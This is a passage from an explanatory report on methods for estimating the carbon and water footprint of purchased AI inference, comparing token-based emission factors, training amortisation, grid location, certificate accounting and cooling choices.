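The formula divides by 1.339 because the ML.ENERGY benchmark divides all the energy of a request, including the energy used to read the prompt, by the number of output tokens. Llopis-Garcia adjusts every benchmark result to a standard mix of 1.13 uncached input tokens for each output token. At a weight of 0.30, the input adds 0.30 × 1.13 = 0.339, so the published energy "per output token" covers 1.339 tokens' worth of work. Without the division, the formula would count the reading of prompts twice. For a bill with exactly the standard mix, the number of effective tokens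 equals the number of output tokens.

For the default chat exchange, the formula gives:

(282 + 0.30 × 928) ÷ 1.339 = 418.5 effective tokens

The customer pays for 1,210 tokens, nearly three times the number of effective tokens. Multiplying billed tokens by a factor meant for effective tokens therefore gives a result about three times too high for an ordinary mix and twelve times too high for a coding agent. If the bill shows only a total, Llopis-Garcia assumes that 85% of it is uncached input, which makes each billed token worth 0.302 effective tokens.

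The evidence for the weight of 0.30 is thin. The ML.ENERGY team ran prompt processing and generation on separate accelerators and published the energy of each. For an 8-billion-parameter model with prompts and answers of equal length, an input token used about 0.30 times the energy of an output token. Other ways of reading the results give 0.17 to 0.27. A 70-billion-parameter model gave 0.54, but Llopis-Garcia excludes that figure because he attributes it to how the team deployed the model. Varying the weight from 0.10 to 0.40 changes the final factor by −33% to +14%.

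### The four terms of the factor

Category 1 covers a service's whole production (a "cradle-to-gate" boundary), so a factor for electricity alone would leave out too much. Llopis-Garcia therefore adds up electricity, hardware, construction and the final training runs. The table gives these in grams of CO2 equivalent, assuming a world-average grid.

| Model class | Electricity | Hardware | Construction | Sum per million effective tokens | Training, per million billed tokens |
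|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 34.8 g | 0.9 g | 0.5 g | 36.1 g | 0.6 g |
| Mid-sized | 113.9 g | 3.3 g | 1.5 g | 118.7 g | 2.9 g |
| Frontier | 424.1 g | 12.8 g | 5.6 g | 442.5 g | 12.8 g |

A dense model counts as mid-sized above 15 billion parameters and as frontier above 70 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, the thresholds are 50 billion and 200 billion.

The electricity term is the whole facility's energy multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity. The hardware term spreads the making and transport of a server with eight accelerators, 3,972 kg in all, over the tokens it produces. Llopis-Garcia bases the weight of emissions on footprints that Dell publishes for similar servers and assumes five years of life, busy 75% of the time. For a mid-sized model at 10,044 output tokens a second:

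Tokens over the server's life = 118 million seconds × 10,044 = 1.19 trillion

Hardware = 3,972 kg ÷ 1.19 trillion = 3.3 g per million tokens

Llopis-Garcia argues that spreading these emissions doesn't break the rule that a purchased server must be entered in full at once, because that rule covers the buyer's own Category 2 emissions, not how a supplier divides its equipment among customers. Construction adds a flat 7.66 grams per kilowatt-hour of server electricity, a figure from a study of Google's data centres.

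### How much training does each token carry?

A developer trains a model once and may then serve it to millions of customers, so each customer's share of the training emissions depends on the model's total use. Kim and colleagues describe one possible approach, which is to divide the training emissions by the number of requests expected over the model's life. Llopis-Garcia divides by expected lifetime tokens instead, but hardly any developer publishes that number or the training emissions.

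The training emissions come from Meta, which reported 420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes for the three sizes of Llama 3.1. The lifetime tokens come from a single remark by OpenAI in October 2025, that its coding model GPT-5-Codex had served over 40 trillion tokens in three weeks. Llopis-Garcia assumes that a model keeps up that rate for a year:

Lifetime tokens = 40 trillion ÷ 21 days × 365 days = 695 trillion

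Training, mid-sized model = 2,040 tonnes ÷ 695 trillion = 2.9 g per million tokens

This calculation combines one company's training with another company's traffic. OpenAI called the model one of its fastest growing, so few others can have had as many users. OpenAI also did not say whether the 40 trillion tokens included cached input. If the mid-sized model processed a tenth as many tokens over its lifetime, its total factor would rise by 68%.

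Bistline and colleagues divide 10,000 tonnes of training emissions by 100 trillion lifetime tokens and get 100 grams per million tokens, 34 times the mid-sized figure. They base the 10,000 tonnes on a reported 11,390 for Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The reported number looks wrong for a single model of that size. It exactly equals the sum of Meta's three figures for Llama 3.1, and the 7 million GPU-hours reported beside it would have used about 4.9 million kWh at the chips' full power, which implies an impossible 2.3 kg per kWh. Still, 10,000 tonnes is a reasonable round number for a frontier model, since training the largest Llama 3.1 model alone emitted 8,930. The lifetime token count is the weaker guess, and Bistline and colleagues show that raising it from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion lowers training's share of their example's footprint from 83% to 5%.

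If a developer replaces a model early, say after three months, its training emissions are divided among fewer tokens and each token's share goes up. In distillation, a large model generates text for training a smaller one. Bistline and colleagues would count the electricity used to generate that text toward the smaller model's footprint, but count the large model's own training only toward the large model's. They compare this to recycled aluminium, whose footprint includes the energy used in reprocessing but not in the original smelting.

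Final training runs took only about 10% of research and development computing at OpenAI and 23% at the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to Epoch AI reconstructions cited by Llopis-Garcia. Llopis-Garcia estimates that all development uses 0.67 to 2.5 times as much energy as serving, but reports it separately and leaves it out of the factor. The range is wide, the estimates rest partly on company spending rather than electricity use, and the ratio describes a whole company rather than the model the customer chose. Replacing the training term with all development energy would raise the mid-sized factor to 1.5–2.9 times its normal value.

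This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves a large part of the footprint out of everyone's total. A customer that follows the method reports the smaller number, and readers must check the line beside it to see that the full figure might be twice as high. Bistline and colleagues go further and put even the final training runs on a separate line.

### One firm's bills

Llopis-Garcia applies the method to an invented European firm with 200 employees. In 2025 the firm uses AI in three ways: its own programs call GPT-4o, 50 employees have ChatGPT Enterprise, and it subscribes to Notion, note-taking software with AI features.

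The bill for GPT-4o lists 90 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens, none of them cached. The customer classifies the model as mid-sized based on its price. OpenAI does not disclose where the model ran, so the customer uses the world-average carbon intensity of grid electricity.

Effective tokens = (30 + 0.30 × 90) ÷ 1.339 = 42.6 million

Running the model = 42.6 × 0.1187 kg = 5.05 kg

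Training = 120 × 0.00293 kg = 0.35 kg

Total = 5.4 kg

ChatGPT Enterprise reports 18,000 messages and no tokens. Each message gets the default 928 input and 282 output tokens, but some conversations use reasoning, which adds hidden output. Llopis-Garcia assumes that 4.98% of them do and that these produce 25 times the usual output, so average output rises by a factor of 1 + 0.0498 × 24 = 2.195, to 619 tokens. (The 25 is a guess, since no provider publishes the number.)

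Effective tokens = 18,000 × (619 + 0.30 × 928) ÷ 1.339 = 12.1 million

The default model was GPT-4o for 223 days of the year and GPT-5, a frontier model, for the other 142. Weighting the two model classes by days gives a rate of 0.2447 kg per million effective tokens, which comes to 2.95 kg. Training adds 0.19 kg, for a total of 3.1 kg.

The two services together come to 8.5 kg for the year. Notion costs €8,000, and its bill doesn't separate the AI from the rest of the subscription, so only the spend-based method is possible. That method gives 769 kg for the whole subscription, 90 times the other two services combined. Llopis-Garcia reports that figure separately and advises against calling it AI emissions. The firm should remove its payments to OpenAI from the spend-based part of Category 1, or it will count those emissions twice.

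Several of the assumptions could change the 8.5 kg a good deal.

| Change of assumption | Total for the two services |
|---|---|
| Every model is one class smaller | 2.5 kg |
| Every model is one class larger, where a larger class exists | 26.1 kg |
| 24% of conversations use reasoning | 12.9 kg |
| Every seat belongs to a heavy user | 39.4 kg |
| Servers run at average instead of best efficiency | About 23 kg |

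Even the highest of these figures is tiny for a company of 200 people. The calculation mainly helps this firm replace a reported figure that was several times too high with one that an auditor can trace.

### The same tokens by two methods

Bistline and colleagues also start from tokens where a customer has them. For models run by large cloud companies, their default energy is 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 per 1,000 output tokens, with a PUE of 1.10. They published these values for comment and intend to revise them. For a million tokens, three quarters of them input, the defaults give:

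Energy = (750 × 0.32 + 250 × 0.96) × 1.10 = 528 Wh, or 0.53 kWh

The token method gives:

Effective tokens = (250,000 + 0.30 × 750,000) ÷ 1.339 = 355,000

Energy, mid-sized model = 0.355 million × 0.2357 kWh per million = 0.084 kWh

The first result is 6.3 times the second. For a frontier model, the token method gives 0.31 kWh, and the ratio falls to 1.7. The weight given to input tokens explains almost none of the difference, since Bistline and colleagues count an input token as a third of an output token, close to Llopis-Garcia's 0.30.

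Most of the gap goes back to Google's 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini prompt. Bistline and colleagues assumed that this prompt, whose length Google has not disclosed, had about 500 tokens, and their defaults follow exactly if 375 of those were input and 125 were output. If the prompt had 1,210 tokens, like Llopis-Garcia's chat exchange, the same 0.24 watt-hours would give much less energy per token. Google's figure also includes cooling and power losses already, so multiplying by a PUE counts them twice, as Llopis-Garcia points out. The gap for a mid-sized model then breaks down like this:

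| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| PUE applied to a figure that already includes it | 1.10 |
| 500 tokens assumed in Google's prompt instead of 1,210 | 2.4 |
| Google's prompt used more energy than the token method gives for 1,210 tokens | 2.4 |
| All three multiplied | 6.3 |

The last factor could mean that Gemini is larger than a mid-sized model, or that the token method, which assumes very efficient server settings, is too optimistic. Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) notes that published benchmarks often reflect heavily used equipment, while real deployments may have uneven demand and long idle periods.

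Bistline and colleagues argue the opposite, that benchmarks overstate the energy use of commercial services by 4 to 20 times. Both claims can be true, because the overstatement comes mainly from tests that handle one request at a time, not from full-batch tests like ML.ENERGY. A customer should therefore not divide the token method's results by a further 4 to 20. For a mid-sized model, the true figure more likely lies between the two methods' results.

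The gap is wider for carbon. On a world-average grid, the million tokens come to 0.37 kg with Bistline's defaults, including training, and 0.045 kg with the token method. Training accounts for about 30% of the difference. Hardware accounts for a small part, at 17 grams per million tokens with Bistline's defaults and less than 2 with the token method. Bistline and colleagues start from only 164 kg for each H100, a footprint Nvidia published in 2025, but assume that the chip handles just 2.4 billion tokens a year. At their own energy per token, a 700-watt chip would then draw an average of about 130 watts, so the hardware default is probably too high.

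The invented $100,000 bill has the same mix of tokens. In this example from Bistline and colleagues, a financial company called FinCo buys 17.6 billion tokens from a service in the eastern United States.

| Method | FinCo's emissions |
|---|---|
| Spending × sector average | 13.4 t |
| Bistline, one energy figure for all tokens, national grid | 9.1 t |
| Bistline, separate input and output, regional grid | 5.4 t |
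| Token method, frontier model | 2.0 t |
| Token method, mid-sized model | 0.5 t |

The 5.4-tonne total includes 1.8 tonnes for training and is calculated with a PUE of 1.45, the American average. Using the default of 1.10 for a large cloud company would lower the total to about 4.7 tonnes. FinCo pays roughly the price of Claude Sonnet, which Llopis-Garcia puts in the mid-sized class, so a user of the token method would report the figure in the last row.

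The cloud-emissions company Greenpixie published a third token-based method in September 2026. As Llopis-Garcia describes it, Greenpixie measured open models on H100 and B200 chips and fitted a statistical model that predicts energy per token from a model's size, its traffic and how it runs. For a closed model, it draws many values from a range of plausible sizes and reports the spread of the results. A customer supplies the token counts from its bill, including which tokens came from the cache and which belonged to cheaper, delayed batches. The method also counts hardware, training and water, and can use hourly grid data.

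Greenpixie's method handles uncertainty about a closed model's size better than three fixed classes do, and it accounts for traffic, which the token method holds constant. But Greenpixie has not published its energy values per token, so nobody else can use its method to estimate emissions from FinCo's bill. Llopis-Garcia's factors, data and calculator are open, and Bistline's defaults are in the white paper.

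### Coding agents

The methods' estimates differ most for agents, because nearly all of an agent's input comes from the cache. Bistline's defaults have no separate rate for cached tokens, although the framework allows one if a provider supplies it. For the coding request of 84,600 input and 400 output tokens, the defaults give 30 watt-hours, 26 times the 1.15 watt-hours that the token method gives for a mid-sized model.

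Llopis-Garcia's second example is a team of fifty developers using coding agents. Anthropic's documented costs of $150 to $250 per developer per month, at list prices, imply about 361 million tokens each. The team's annual emissions are 2.1 tonnes with a mid-sized model and 8.3 tonnes with a frontier one. The higher figure assumes a frontier model's energy use but mid-range prices. At frontier prices, the same spending buys fewer tokens, so emissions fall to about 5.0 tonnes.

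Training makes up about 30% of the 2.1 tonnes, compared with 6% of the emissions from the small firm's GPT-4o bill. The method adds a share of training for every billed token, including cached ones, so if an agent rereads a file a hundred times, the file's share of training is counted a hundred times. This follows from the definition of lifetime tokens, but it makes the uncertain training term matter most for the heaviest users.

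The engineer in an independent study by Vartziotis and colleagues used about 430 million tokens a month, so 361 million is realistic for someone who works with an agent all day. It is too high for developers in general, because OpenRouter traffic averages at most 16 million tokens per registered developer per month.

The energy use is less certain. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated about 250 kWh for the ten weeks with an energy model that includes rereading cached text, and about 10 kWh with EcoLogits. Applying the token method to the main log, with newly stored text counted as uncached input, gives about 11 kWh if every model was mid-sized and 43 kWh if every one was a frontier model. The 10 and 11 kWh estimates are close only by coincidence, because EcoLogits assigns much more energy to each output token than the token method does, and none to the input.

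The weight for cached tokens explains little of the gap between the token method's estimate and 250 kWh, although it looks like the least certain part of the method. In the typical request that Vartziotis and colleagues describe, a cached token uses roughly 0.04 to 0.07 times as much energy as an output token, close to Llopis-Garcia's 0.05. The larger difference is that they start from far more energy per output token. They assume batches of 16 requests, while the token method uses benchmark runs with batches of 128 to 512. In their model, the server also rereads the whole context for every token it writes, so a fixed weight for cached tokens would be too low for long answers.

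Nobody has checked any of these methods against metered electricity from a commercial service. Vartziotis and colleagues tested their energy model only on requests of 500 input and 500 output tokens, but their engineer's typical request had more than 150,000 tokens of context. Llopis-Garcia has proposed running an open model on metered H100 servers and comparing the readings with the method's predictions. That would test the energy per token, but not the batch sizes that OpenAI or Anthropic use.

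## Why does the same inference have a different footprint in different places?

A request to a model uses about the same computing energy wherever the servers are, if the hardware and batching are the same. Its carbon and water footprints can still vary several-fold because power stations, climates and cooling systems differ. Accounting conventions can also change the figure for a single data centre as much as moving it to another country would.

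### One request in four places

Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) directly compares the same request in different places. Berget AI is a Swedish company that hosts open-weight models, so it gains if customers prefer servers on a clean grid. It developed the method with researchers from the Stockholm Environment Institute and two non-profits, WattTime and Klimatkollen, and published the code. The table gives its October 2026 figures for a typical request (5,000 input and 387 output tokens) to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on identical hardware.

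| Place | Grid's carbon intensity | CO2 equivalent per request |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.008 kg/kWh | 0.4 g |
| Ireland | 0.224 kg/kWh | 1.6 g |
| Germany | 0.337 kg/kWh | 2.5 g |
| Texas | 0.333 kg/kWh | 3.2 g |

The Texan grid is about 42 times as carbon-intensive as the Swedish one, but the request's footprint is only 8.5 times as large in Texas because the figures include making the hardware, which adds about 0.3 grams in either place. Hardware accounts for 89% of the Swedish total and a tenth of the Texan one.

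The German and Texan grids have almost the same carbon intensity, so most of the gap in emissions per request probably comes from cooling. Berget AI says PUE is about 1.15 in Nordic data centres that cool with outside air and rises towards 1.8 in hot climates. But the Allen Institute's data centre in Texas has a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, according to Morrison and colleagues. If Berget AI used 1.8 for Texas, a PUE of 1.2 would lower the request's emissions from 3.2 grams to about 2.2, which is less than the German figure.

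The Swedish figure depends heavily on two other inputs. Berget AI assumes 1,000 kg of emissions for making each GPU, about twice what Morrison and colleagues and Llopis-Garcia assume for an older chip. With half that amount, the Swedish request would cause 0.21 grams and the Texan one would cause 14 times as much. Llopis-Garcia also puts Sweden's carbon intensity at 0.038 kg per kWh, nearly five times Berget AI's value, because he counts emissions from producing fuels as well as burning them. Using his values for both grids would lower the ratio to about 6.6. Sweden's footprint is far lower in every version, but the ratio of 8.5 is imprecise. Berget AI had sent journalists a tenfold difference under embargo, then corrected its grid data on the day of release.

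The gap between locations in Llopis-Garcia's factors for a mid-sized model also narrows as the factors include more of the life cycle. Singapore's grid is 13 times as carbon-intensive as Sweden's, but running the model in Singapore causes about nine times the emissions of running it in Sweden when hardware and construction are included. Adding a share of training for an ordinary mix of tokens lowers the ratio to less than six.

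### When the region is unknown

Most customers of closed models don't know which data centre answers them. Llopis-Garcia's rule depends on what the contract promises:

- If the customer has fixed the region, it uses that region's grid.
- If the provider is bound by contract to process the data in the European Union, the customer uses the EU average of 0.236 kg per kWh. A marketing statement about where the provider stores data is not enough.
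- In all other cases, the customer uses the world average of 0.483 kg.

Other methods fall back on different averages. Bistline and colleagues use the US average, which is about a fifth below the world average in Llopis-Garcia's data. The Sustainable AI Group uses the average for the provider's own data centres or, if that isn't available, the US average. EcoLogits uses the world average unless the user changes it.

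The world average is more likely to be too high than too low for a commercial service. Of the fifteen specific regions in Llopis-Garcia's main table, only Japan and Singapore are above it. The small European firm's GPT-4o emissions, which were 5.4 kg at the world average, would be 5.6 kg if the servers were in Singapore and 0.9 kg if they were in Sweden.

Even knowing the country may not be precise enough. One of the large cloud regions in Canada is at Varennes, in Quebec, where hydropower supplies 94% of the electricity. Quebec's carbon intensity is 0.027 kg per kWh and Canada's is 0.174, so a customer who used the national figure would overstate the electricity emissions more than sixfold. The year of the grid data also matters, though less. Changing from 2023 to 2024 data lowers the footprint of running a mid-sized model in France by 17%.

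### Average and marginal intensity

These carbon intensities are all annual averages, calculated by dividing the total emissions of a grid's power stations by the electricity they generated. The marginal intensity is the extra emissions caused by using one more kilowatt-hour.

Suppose a grid gets 90% of its electricity from hydropower and nuclear plants that emit almost nothing, and 10% from gas plants that emit 0.4 kg per kWh. Its average intensity is 0.04 kg per kWh. But if the clean plants are already generating all they can, the gas plants must meet any additional demand, so the marginal intensity is 0.4 kg per kWh, ten times the average.

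This response of existing power stations is called the "operating margin". Lasting new demand may also lead companies to build new stations, whose emissions make up the "build margin". If new stations emitted 0.05 kg per kWh and an analyst weighted the two margins equally, the combined figure would be 0.225 kg per kWh. There is no agreed weighting. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) summarises responses on how to combine the two margins.

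Average intensity suits an inventory because the users' shares add up to the grid's actual emissions. If everyone on the invented grid reported 0.4 kg per kWh, their total would be ten times the real one. Marginal intensity is better for decisions, such as whether to move a service from Texas to Sweden. Extra demand in Sweden may leave less clean electricity to export to neighbours that burn more fuel. Berget AI planned to add marginal rates to its calculator in November 2026 and warns that they may significantly change the Swedish result.

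A customer would struggle to use marginal rates because, as Llopis-Garcia notes, they require hourly data on the provider's hardware and load, which the customer doesn't have. Bistline and colleagues would allow a marginal figure only as an optional addition. Timing may also matter less than place. In measurements by Dodge and colleagues (2022), cited by Llopis-Garcia, the region changed the emissions of one cloud training job by a factor of 3.7, while the hour of the day changed them by up to 8%.

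### Location-based and market-based figures

The GHG Protocol requires companies to report their Scope 2 emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the intensity of the electricity a company has bought under contract, including through certificates. Each certificate represents a fixed amount of renewable generation and can be sold separately from the electricity.

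In this invented example, a hosting company's servers use 1 million kWh on a grid with an average intensity of 0.4 kg CO2e per kWh. The company buys wind certificates for 900,000 kWh. For the remaining 100,000 kWh, it uses the intensity of the "residual mix", the grid electricity left after removing what other buyers have claimed, which is 0.5 kg CO2e per kWh here.

Location-based = 1,000,000 × 0.4 = 400 tonnes

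Market-based = 900,000 × 0 + 100,000 × 0.5 = 50 tonnes

If a bank is responsible for 1% of the servers' work, its share is 4 tonnes by the first method and 0.5 tonnes by the second. Google's market-based figure of 0.03 grams for a Gemini prompt therefore can't be compared directly with Berget AI's location-based figures.

Neither method measures how the certificate purchase affected the grid's emissions. If the purchase helped pay for a new wind farm, emissions may have fallen, but the location-based figure would hardly change. If the wind farm would have run anyway, emissions stayed the same, but the certificates still cut the market-based figure from 500 tonnes (using the residual mix for all the electricity) to 50.

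### Certificates for suppliers' electricity

The two-method rule covers only Scope 2. For Scope 3, the current rules require location-based figures, according to Mooldijk and Fraser (2026) in *Accounting for real decarbonisation of tech supply chains*, a discussion paper from the NewClimate Institute. They criticise Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft for also applying market-based accounting to their suppliers' emissions, and call this "common malpractice". Meta does so more narrowly than the others, counting certificates towards the electricity used to build data centres and the electricity used in leased ones, but not towards the electricity used to make data centre hardware.

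Mooldijk and Fraser use Apple as their example because it also publishes the location-based figure in an annex. In 2025, Apple's manufacturing emissions were 32.3 million tonnes by the location-based method and 8.1 million by the market-based method. Of the renewable electricity that Apple claimed for its suppliers, 55% came from standalone certificates and 39% from power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts with a particular generator. Mooldijk and Fraser found no location-based Scope 3 figures for Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

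They argue that much of the reduction may not reflect a real fall in emissions. Several modelling studies they cite found that buying certificates to match a year's electricity use does little to increase renewable capacity. Apple's reduction is therefore probably overstated, but these findings don't show by how much, especially as the share of long-term contracts has been growing.

Their paper includes no replies from the companies. Apple's report, which they cite, describes standalone certificates as an interim solution. They concede that location-based figures alone would be unfair to Apple, since a company that helped its suppliers finance new solar farms would report the same emissions as one that bought its suppliers cheap certificates. They would keep the location-based figure as the main one and add a stricter market-based figure beside it. Readers could then see both figures, which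 they can't do now for three of the five companies.

The rules may move towards the companies' practice. KPMG expects that the merged GHG Protocol standard could introduce market-based figures beyond Scope 2.

### Hourly matching

Mooldijk and Fraser want a stricter figure that matches electricity use with clean generation hour by hour. The GHG Protocol proposed this for Scope 2 in October 2025. But under the current guidance, certificates should match the time of consumption "as close as possible", and companies usually match over a year.

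Suppose a data centre uses 1 MWh every hour, or 24 MWh a day. Its operator buys certificates for 24 MWh of solar power a day, generated over eight hours at 3 MWh an hour. With annual matching, the certificates cover all the electricity the data centre uses, so the operator reports zero emissions. With hourly matching, they cover only the eight sunny hours. The operator would have to report the other 16 MWh at the residual mix, which at 0.5 kg per kWh comes to 8 tonnes a day. Its surplus midday certificates would not reduce that figure. To lower it, the operator would have to buy wind power, storage or something else that can supply electricity at night.

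The proposal's "deliverability" rule would also require the clean electricity to come from somewhere that could plausibly supply the user. A company with no residual-mix figure would have to apply a fossil-fuel factor to its unmatched consumption instead of the grid average. To make the change easier, smaller organisations would be exempt from hourly matching, companies without hourly readings could use standard load profiles, and a legacy clause would protect existing contracts.

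Most respondents to the consultation disliked the main idea. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) gives the shares, which don't always add up to 100% because of rounding:

| Proposal | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly matching | 22% | 7% | 70% |
| Deliverability | 30% | 11% | 59% |
| Exemption for smaller organisations | 76% | 9% | 14% |

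About 90% supported the legacy clause. Among companies, only 12% supported hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. The most common objections were that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy, that it would be hard to administer and audit, and that it should be optional. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports that some respondents also defended the existing method in principle, because they think it correctly records what a company buys and so needs no physical link to the electricity the company uses.

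These percentages are a poor test of the proposal's merits because companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, and many of them would bear the cost. The first objection is the most serious, but its strength depends on whether today's purchases lead to new clean power. If they mostly don't, as the studies cited by Mooldijk and Fraser suggest, a company that stops buying certificates does little harm to the climate. If some do, a rule that deterred those buyers could raise emissions.

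Gavin McCormick of WattTime, one of Berget AI's partners, described a third option to Trellis as "cheap but more impactful". Companies would be recognized for investments that cut emissions on grids with a lot of fossil fuel, even where they have no operations. Any figure calculated this way would depend on marginal intensity, which is uncertain.

In July 2026, GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several market-based approaches instead of approving the proposal, and the working group was due to resume in September. The Scope 2 revision is now part of the merged standard, whose draft is due in 2027. Annual matching remains acceptable until the new text takes effect.

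The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets rules for corporate climate targets, has a new standard that requires large electricity users to disclose how much of their use they match hourly, but not to reach any particular share. Wright (2026) reported in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that some of Britain's largest businesses might have to review their electricity tariffs as a result.

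### Scopes for water

The GHG Protocol's scopes apply only to greenhouse gases, so there is no official Scope 3 for water. Li and colleagues apply the same labels to water in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, where Scope 1 is the water a data centre uses on site for cooling, Scope 2 is the water power stations use to generate its electricity, and Scope 3 is the water used in the supply chain, mainly for making chips.

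The scope labels are defined relative to the data centre's operator. For a bank that buys access to a hosted model, or a developer whose weights run on other people's machines, all three kinds of water use are somewhere in the value chain. Reporting on-site, off-site and manufacturing water separately is therefore clearer than quoting "Scope 3 water".

Manufacturing seems to account for only a small part of the water footprint. Morrison and colleagues estimated that it takes about 103 litres of water to make one H100 chip, including the mining of rare earths, or 0.003 litres for each hour of a four-year life. When the chip runs at full power in the Allen Institute's Texas data centre, generating its electricity consumes about one litre an hour. The manufacturing figure is rough because it relies on an outside estimate of water use per square centimetre of silicon.

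### Two sites with similar carbon

The Allen Institute trained most of its OLMo models in Texas and the 13-billion-parameter one in Iowa. The two sites are useful to compare because Morrison and colleagues put on-site water at zero for both. The last two rows show the results of the carbon and water formulas for 1,000 kWh of computing.

| | Texas | Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity | 0.332 kg/kWh | 0.352 kg/kWh |
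| Off-site water | 1.29 L/kWh | 3.10 L/kWh |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Carbon for 1,000 kWh | 398 kg | 394 kg |
| Water for 1,000 kWh | 1,548 L | 3,472 L |

The carbon footprints are within about 1% of each other, but the work in Iowa consumes more than twice as much water. The institute's own totals show the effect. Its experiments for the 13B model caused 46 tonnes of emissions and consumed 402,000 litres of water, while those for the 7B models caused 65 tonnes and consumed 252,000 litres.

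The carbon comparison depends on which grid area the analyst uses. The 0.352 figure is an average for Iowa. Llopis-Garcia uses the wider grid region that supplies the state, where power stations emit about 0.42 kg per kWh, about a quarter more than those in Texas. The 3.10 litre figure appears to be for that wider region too, since it matches his water figure for it. The Iowa column therefore probably combines a carbon figure for the state with a water figure for the wider region.

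### Cooling systems

Evaporative cooling uses little electricity. A closed loop recirculates the same water and can release its heat to the outside air through radiators. The Allen Institute's loop evaporates no water, so its on-site water figure is zero, but some closed loops pass their heat to a tower that evaporates water.

Dry cooling saves water on site but uses more electricity, and generating that extra electricity can consume more water than the cooling saves. Suppose an evaporative data centre has a PUE of 1.1 and consumes 1 litre of water on site per kWh of computing, while a dry one has a PUE of 1.3 and consumes none. The dry one needs an extra 0.2 kWh of electricity per kWh of computing, so it saves water overall only if the power stations consume less than 5 litres per kWh. At 1.29 litres, as in Texas, the total per kWh of computing is 1.7 litres for the dry system and 2.4 for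 the evaporative one. At the 9.5 litres that Llopis-Garcia's data imply for Oregon, the dry system consumes 12.4 litres and the evaporative one 11.5. In both places, the dry system also causes 18% more carbon emissions than the evaporative one.

Climate doesn't reliably predict on-site water use. Llopis-Garcia lists 0.02 litres per kWh for cool Stockholm and 1.57 for hot Singapore, but figures for Texas vary widely. The Allen Institute gives zero, Llopis-Garcia gives 0.29, and Berget AI's figure of 6 millilitres of cooling water per Kimi K3 request implies well over 1 litre per kWh.

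### Withdrawal and consumption

Some published on-site figures are for withdrawal. As water evaporates from a cooling tower, minerals build up in the rest, so the operator has to drain some of it and refill. Llopis-Garcia takes a conversion from a calculation by Amazon Web Services, in which the minerals reach three times their original concentration. The operator then drains one litre for every two that evaporate:

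Withdrawal = 2 litres evaporated + 1 litre drained = 1.5 × consumption

Singapore's 1.57 litres is a withdrawal figure. Consumption is about 1.05 litres, assuming that data centres consume 67% of the water they withdraw. That share is a fair approximation, since Microsoft, Meta and Google disclose shares of 62%, 72% and 78%. Treating withdrawal as consumption overstates on-site water consumption by about half, which is much less than the fourteenfold error that the same mistake causes for American power stations.

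### Reservoirs

Analysts disagree about whether to attribute evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs to electricity generation. Some of the water would have evaporated without the dam, and many reservoirs are also used for irrigation, flood control or drinking water. Llopis-Garcia calculates the total with and without this evaporation and prefers neither method. The table gives his results for running a mid-sized model, per million effective tokens.

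| Place | Carbon | Water, counting reservoirs | Water, leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 14 g | 1.42 L | 0.33 L |
| Northern Virginia | 77 g | 0.57 L | 0.48 L |
| Oregon | 81 g | 2.26 L | 0.15 L |
| Germany | 91 g | 0.48 L | 0.42 L |
| Texas | 93 g | 0.35 L | 0.33 L |
| Iowa | 116 g | 0.75 L | 0.42 L |

Inference in Sweden causes less than a sixth of the emissions of inference in Germany, but it consumes three times as much water if evaporation from hydropower reservoirs is counted. Without that evaporation, Sweden's water use is also lower than Germany's. Of the eleven regions with well-sourced data, Oregon has the highest water total when reservoir evaporation is counted and the lowest when it is not.

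Much of the difference between the Allen Institute's sites also comes from reservoirs. Excluding them lowers off-site water to about 1.7 litres per kWh in Iowa and 1.2 in Texas, which removes three quarters of the gap.

Virginia and Texas are a more reliable example of the conflict between carbon and water. Virginia's emissions are 18% lower than Texas's, but its water consumption is higher under either convention. This is probably because the region around Virginia has a lot of nuclear power, which emits little carbon but evaporates water for cooling, while Texas has a lot of wind power.

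All the off-site water figures use power-station data from 2018, while the carbon figures use data from 2023. The water figures are good enough to show large differences, but a difference of about 10% means little. Llopis-Garcia gives no default water figure for an unknown region, so a customer who doesn't know where the servers are can estimate carbon but has to leave water blank.

### Local scarcity

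Consuming a litre of water matters more in a dry place than in a wet one. Multiplying consumption by a scarcity factor can account for this. Llopis-Garcia uses the AWARE factors, which compare how much water each region has left after people and ecosystems have taken what they need. The factor is 13.56 for Texas and 0.64 for Japan, so a litre consumed in Texas counts for about 21 times as much as one consumed in Japan.

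A data centre in Tokyo consumes 0.16 litres of water on site per million effective tokens, and one in Texas consumes 0.046 litres. Weighting reverses the order, giving 0.10 for Tokyo and 0.62 for Texas.

Llopis-Garcia weights only the on-site water, because he knows roughly where the data centre is but not which rivers its power stations use. Off-site water makes up at least 69% of the total in every region he could calculate, so the weighting leaves out most of the consumption. The weighting is also coarse, with one factor for all of Texas, from the humid Gulf coast to the desert around El Paso.

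## What must companies disclose, and what do AI companies report?

Three laws, two European and one Californian, come closest to making companies report the footprint of AI inference. None requires a provider to tell its customers how much energy a model uses per token.

| Law | Who must report | From when | Who sees the figures | Is there a figure for inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Already in force; separate line for cloud services from financial year 2027 | The public | No, though purchased inference may be part of the cloud line |
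| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Regulators | Disputed |
| California's SB 253 | US companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in California | Scopes 1 and 2 from November 2026; Scope 3 planned for 2027, now blocked | The public | No |

### Large companies in the European Union

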